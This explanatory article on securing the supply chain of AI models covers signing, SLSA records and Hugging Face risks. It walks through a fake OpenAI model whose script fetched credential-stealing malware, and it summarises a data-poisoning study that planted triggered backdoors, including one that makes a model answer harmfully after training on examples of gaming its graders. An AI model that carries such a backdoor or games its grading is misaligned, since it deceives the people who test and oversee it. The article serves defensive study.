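Pinning and safer file formats each block a particular kind of attack. When Caspi called for "higher scrutiny" of AI components in the CIO Influence interview, he recommended four broader practices:

1. Judge whether a model and its provider deserve trust.
2. Find out where and how the organization uses AI.
3. Set clear rules for that use before something goes wrong.
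4. Model the threats, which means working out in advance how an attack could happen.

Caspi doesn't explain how to carry these out. The closest thing to instructions is the checklist that Legit Security published on its blog in May 2024. Legit advises companies to first find out which models their developers download from Hugging Face, which applications use them and which of those applications matter most to the business. It then recommends scanning the models regularly and replacing any whose license forbids how the company uses them. If a model has few downloads or likes, or little recent activity, Legit suggests switching to a popular alternative or analyzing the model thoroughly. It also recommends looking at the publisher's record and the training data, and choosing safetensors over pickle.

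Legit's products automate part of this list. The feature Legit Security announced in May 2024 flagged Hugging Face models with unsafe files, insecure storage or a low reputation. That August, Legit Security (2024) launched a dashboard that keeps an inventory of models and applies a company's policies when a risky one appears. A 2025 update, described in CIO Influence's *Legit Security Unveils Upgraded AI Security Command Center*, added a heat map of the teams that introduce the most AI security issues. Legit also promised that the update would show unapproved models even when an engineer tries to get around the rules. These features help with Caspi's first three practices, but customers still have to model the threats themselves.

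Most of the checks come from work on code libraries, and they usually reveal less about a model:

| Check | On a code library | On a model | What the model check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List the packages a project names | List the models a project names | Models that people download by hand |
| Scanning | Look up the version in records of known flaws | Search the files for dangerous code | Harmful behavior in the weights |
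| License | Read the terms of the library and its dependencies | Read the terms of the model and its base model | Restrictions on undisclosed training data |
| Reputation | Look at maintainers, downloads and activity | Look at the publisher, downloads and likes | Fake accounts and stolen ones |
| Fixed version | Record the exact release | Pin the commit | Harm already present in that commit |
| Origin | Check the signature and build record | Check the signature and training record | A dishonest or deceived publisher |
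| Review | Read the source code | Read any accompanying code and test the model | Behavior that the tests never trigger |

### What signatures and other records prove

Caspi backed the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) in his August 2024 post for Legit Security. The idea of extending SLSA to models was about a year old by then. Google (2023) had proposed protecting models with SLSA and with Sigstore, a set of tools for signing software.

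A signature shows who released a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Suppose "oldlab" signs its translator:

1. A signing tool calculates a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.
2. The tool signs the list of hashes in oldlab's name.
3. A user downloads the model, recalculates the hashes and checks that they match the list and that the signature is oldlab's.

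An attacker who took over the abandoned name "oldlab" could upload a different model but could not produce the original publisher's signature. The user would notice the change only if they required a signature and knew whose to expect. They also can't tell from a valid signature how oldlab trained the model or how it behaves.

For an ordinary program, the build system can produce a SLSA build record of which source code and process produced the finished file. If the build system signs the record, a user can check that a release came from the published source code and not from an attacker's laptop. A similar record for a model would identify the training code, the starting model and the datasets.

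Such a record is harder to make for a model. Chuvakin (2025), in *Same same but also different*, a guide to Google's approach, notes that training takes a long time and often involves improvised steps that nobody records in one place. The record is also harder to check. Someone who doubts a program's build record can often rebuild the program and compare the results, but few users could afford to retrain a large model.

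An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets and software libraries. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends a training data manifest that records each source's version, origin, hash and any processing. If a dataset turns out to have been poisoned, a company could search these lists for affected models. A talk at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific computing, presented such searches as a goal of combining signatures, SLSA records and bills of materials. But a publisher can leave a component out, and a signature on the list proves only who wrote it.

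CoSAI, which Legit joined as a sponsoring member, has made more progress on signing than on SLSA. Its governing board approved the paper *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) in September 2025, and the coalition released it that November. Members did not start work on maturity levels that would extend SLSA to models until after that paper. The coalition released two more papers in May 2026, but they were about AI agents, according to CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Unveils New Agentic Identity and Security Research* (2026). Caspi had expected the SLSA work to tell companies how to evaluate AI software throughout its life, but the coalition's publications so far cover only part of that.

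Publishers now have a common way to sign models. The Open Source Security Foundation introduced a specification in June 2025, with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and other companies (OpenSSF, 2025). IBM and the AI company Cohere adopted model signing during the work on CoSAI's paper. It is hard to tell how much further the practice has spread by late 2026, since nobody seems to have published a count of signed models, and a company can help write a specification without signing its own models.

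Hubs could make signatures much more useful by checking them for everyone. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a system where a hub verifies a signature and shows the result on the model's page, so users can rely on the hub or repeat the check themselves. It leaves trusted records of training as a future step.

### Testing the checks on a fake OpenAI model

In May 2026, a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. An account named "Open-OSS" had published it under the same name, with an almost identical description that linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The fake gained about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Hugging Face removed it after HiddenLayer reported it.

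The fake's instructions differed from OpenAI's only in telling users to download the repository and run a script. The script first printed fake training output to look like a normal model loader. It then called a function named like a safety check, `_verify_checksum_integrity`, which fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command installed a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

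The fake would have passed a check based on popularity, and a developer who followed Legit's advice to replace obscure models with popular ones might even have chosen it. HiddenLayer believes that the attacker almost certainly inflated the numbers, so the 244,000 downloads don't show how many people ran the script. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. A reputation check could have caught the fraud if it had examined these accounts instead of only counting likes.

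Endor Labs, another security company, relies on similar signals, scoring Hugging Face models on security, activity, popularity and quality. In SecurityWeek's *New Scoring System Helps Secure the Open Source AI Model Supply Chain*, Endor's founding engineer George Apostolopoulos says that models with a low reputation are the most likely to be malicious. That may be true of most malicious models, but an attacker who knows that companies filter by popularity has a reason to fake it. Low popularity is therefore a better reason to suspect a model than high popularity is to trust it. Endor's security score might have done better on the fake, because its scans also look for malicious code in the examples supplied with a model.

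Checking the publisher, which is also on Legit's checklist, would have been more effective than counting downloads. A developer who followed a link from OpenAI's own website would have reached a different account from "Open-OSS". A company policy that approved only models from named accounts would also have excluded "Open-OSS", as long as employees obeyed it, but a policy that approved "Privacy Filter" by name might have let the "Open-OSS" model through.

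Several other checks would have missed the attack because it was in an ordinary script:

- Safetensors would have made no difference, because users ran the script themselves.
- A scanner that examines only pickle files would have had no reason to open it. Hugging Face's scanning still had gaps that November, when it gave no warning about a credential-stealing model that contained no weights, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).
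- Pinning would have fixed the script but not the command it fetched. The attacker could change the malware on the text-sharing site without touching the repository.
- The fake's near-verbatim copy of OpenAI's description would probably have satisfied anyone who checked the license.

A signature would have helped only if OpenAI had signed the real model and the user had insisted on OpenAI's signature. The attacker could have signed the fake with another identity, and a tool that accepted any valid signature would have approved it.

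Reading the script would have exposed the attack, as it does with code libraries. The script turned off a security check on web connections, decoded a hidden address and passed whatever it found there to the Windows command line, none of which a model loader needs to do. A trial run would have been less reliable. On Linux and Mac computers the attack failed without showing an error, and the Windows malware checked for signs that it was running in a virtual machine, where researchers often test suspicious programs.

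Caspi's fourth practice, asking where the model will run, could have limited the damage even if every other check had failed. A team that had asked might have used an isolated machine with no saved passwords, where the thief would have found little to steal.

### Backdoors that no file check can find

The fake was dangerous because of its code, which a person could read. A backdoor in a model's weights is much harder to find. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a name or phrase, and then does what the attacker chose. For example, *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* describes a login system whose backdoor lets in anyone who supplies a certain input.

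An attacker could train such a model, save it as safetensors, sign it and publish it under their own name. The file would contain no code for a scanner to find, and the signature would be valid. CoSAI also warns that someone could alter a stored model's weights directly, and that small changes might have little noticeable effect until they reach some critical threshold.

Users might hope to catch a backdoor by inspecting the training data. An experiment by Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, shows how this can fail. The researchers used Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights:

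1. They told the model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of whole numbers, so the data contained no German words.
2. They had the same model, without the German instruction, continue up to 100,000 lists for other users.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the model on the 5,000 "poisoned" examples alone. It never answered in German, even when a question mentioned Michael.
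4. They trained another copy on the poisoned and clean examples together. With all 100,000 clean examples, it answered in German to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael. When a question contained another name or none, it never did.

The clean examples, which seem harmless, made the poisoning work. In the poisoned set, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the set doesn't show which of them goes with German. The researchers suggest that the model then associates German mainly with the task. The clean examples contain the same task without German, so the model connects German with the name instead. When the researchers removed the name from the poisoned examples, the effect disappeared.

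Clarke and colleagues also produced a more worrying backdoor. They paired examples of an AI assistant gaming the way its work was graded with an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about as often as before training. When the cheating examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate hardly changed under an ordinary instruction, so a tester who used only ordinary prompts would have missed the increase.

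These results weaken the case for relying on a bill of materials. An accurate list could name both datasets, and an auditor who examined each separately could approve both. Even training a test model on the suspicious dataset would not have revealed the problem. An auditor who compared the two datasets might notice that one always mentioned Michael, but an attacker could choose a less obvious trigger. The list would still help a company find affected models after someone else discovered the problem.

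The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, in small models, and the effect was strongest when the clean data closely matched the poisoned data. Their study shows that a developer can't rule out a backdoor by checking the file, the publisher's signature and each dataset in turn, though it doesn't show that attackers are publishing such models on Hugging Face. Since detection is so uncertain, it makes sense to limit what a model can do. For example, a translation model with no access to customer records can't leak them, even if it has a backdoor.

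### Defending the whole software factory

In his June 2024 essay for Legit Security, Caspi supported his complaint about the focus on third-party components with the company's survey of members of the Information Systems Security Association, a professional body. Of the respondents, 71% focused mainly on securing third-party or open-source dependencies, while 29% considered every link in the supply chain. Caspi called the majority's view "dangerously narrow". Legit doesn't say how many people responded, and it sells tools for the broader approach.

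The essay's main example supports the argument better than the survey does. In 2020, attackers compromised the build servers of SolarWinds, a company that makes network management software, and inserted malicious code into an update. The breach affected 18,000 customers, according to Legit Security. The update had a valid SolarWinds signature because the attackers changed the software before the company signed it. A customer who checked the publisher and the signature would still have installed it.

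Models can be vulnerable in the same way. Different teams often handle training, fine-tuning and deployment, and they store the model between stages. CoSAI warns that an insider could change the stored weights if the permissions are wrong. It recommends signing each saved version and verifying it before the next stage. The company that makes the model has to do this, since its customers see only the final file.

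The essay also warns about passwords and access keys that developers leave in code. A developer might paste in a key to test a feature, then forget to remove it. This happens often on Hugging Face, where people publish small apps called Spaces and anyone can read a public Space's code. On December 1, 2026, Legit Security reported that thousands of keys leaked in Spaces still worked.

Hugging Face scans for such keys with a tool called TruffleHog each time someone uploads files, and it emails the user if it finds one that works, according to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*. But the email doesn't cancel the key, and users can turn these emails off. A key deleted from the latest version of an app also stays in the repository's history.

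The problem extends to datasets. Ayrey reports in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* that a scan of every public dataset on Hugging Face found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets. Some of the credentials gave access to cloud storage or databases.

A leaked access token can also undermine the checks that Caspi recommends for models. The security company Lasso found more than 1,600 working Hugging Face tokens in public code, which gave access to the accounts of hundreds of organizations, according to SecurityWeek's *Major Organizations Using ‘Hugging Face’ AI Tools Put at Risk*. If a token permits uploads, an attacker can use it to replace a model in the publisher's real account. A developer who checked the account's name and history would find nothing wrong. Pinning would still protect programs that already used an earlier revision, and a required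 signature would expose the new files unless the attacker had also stolen the means to sign them.
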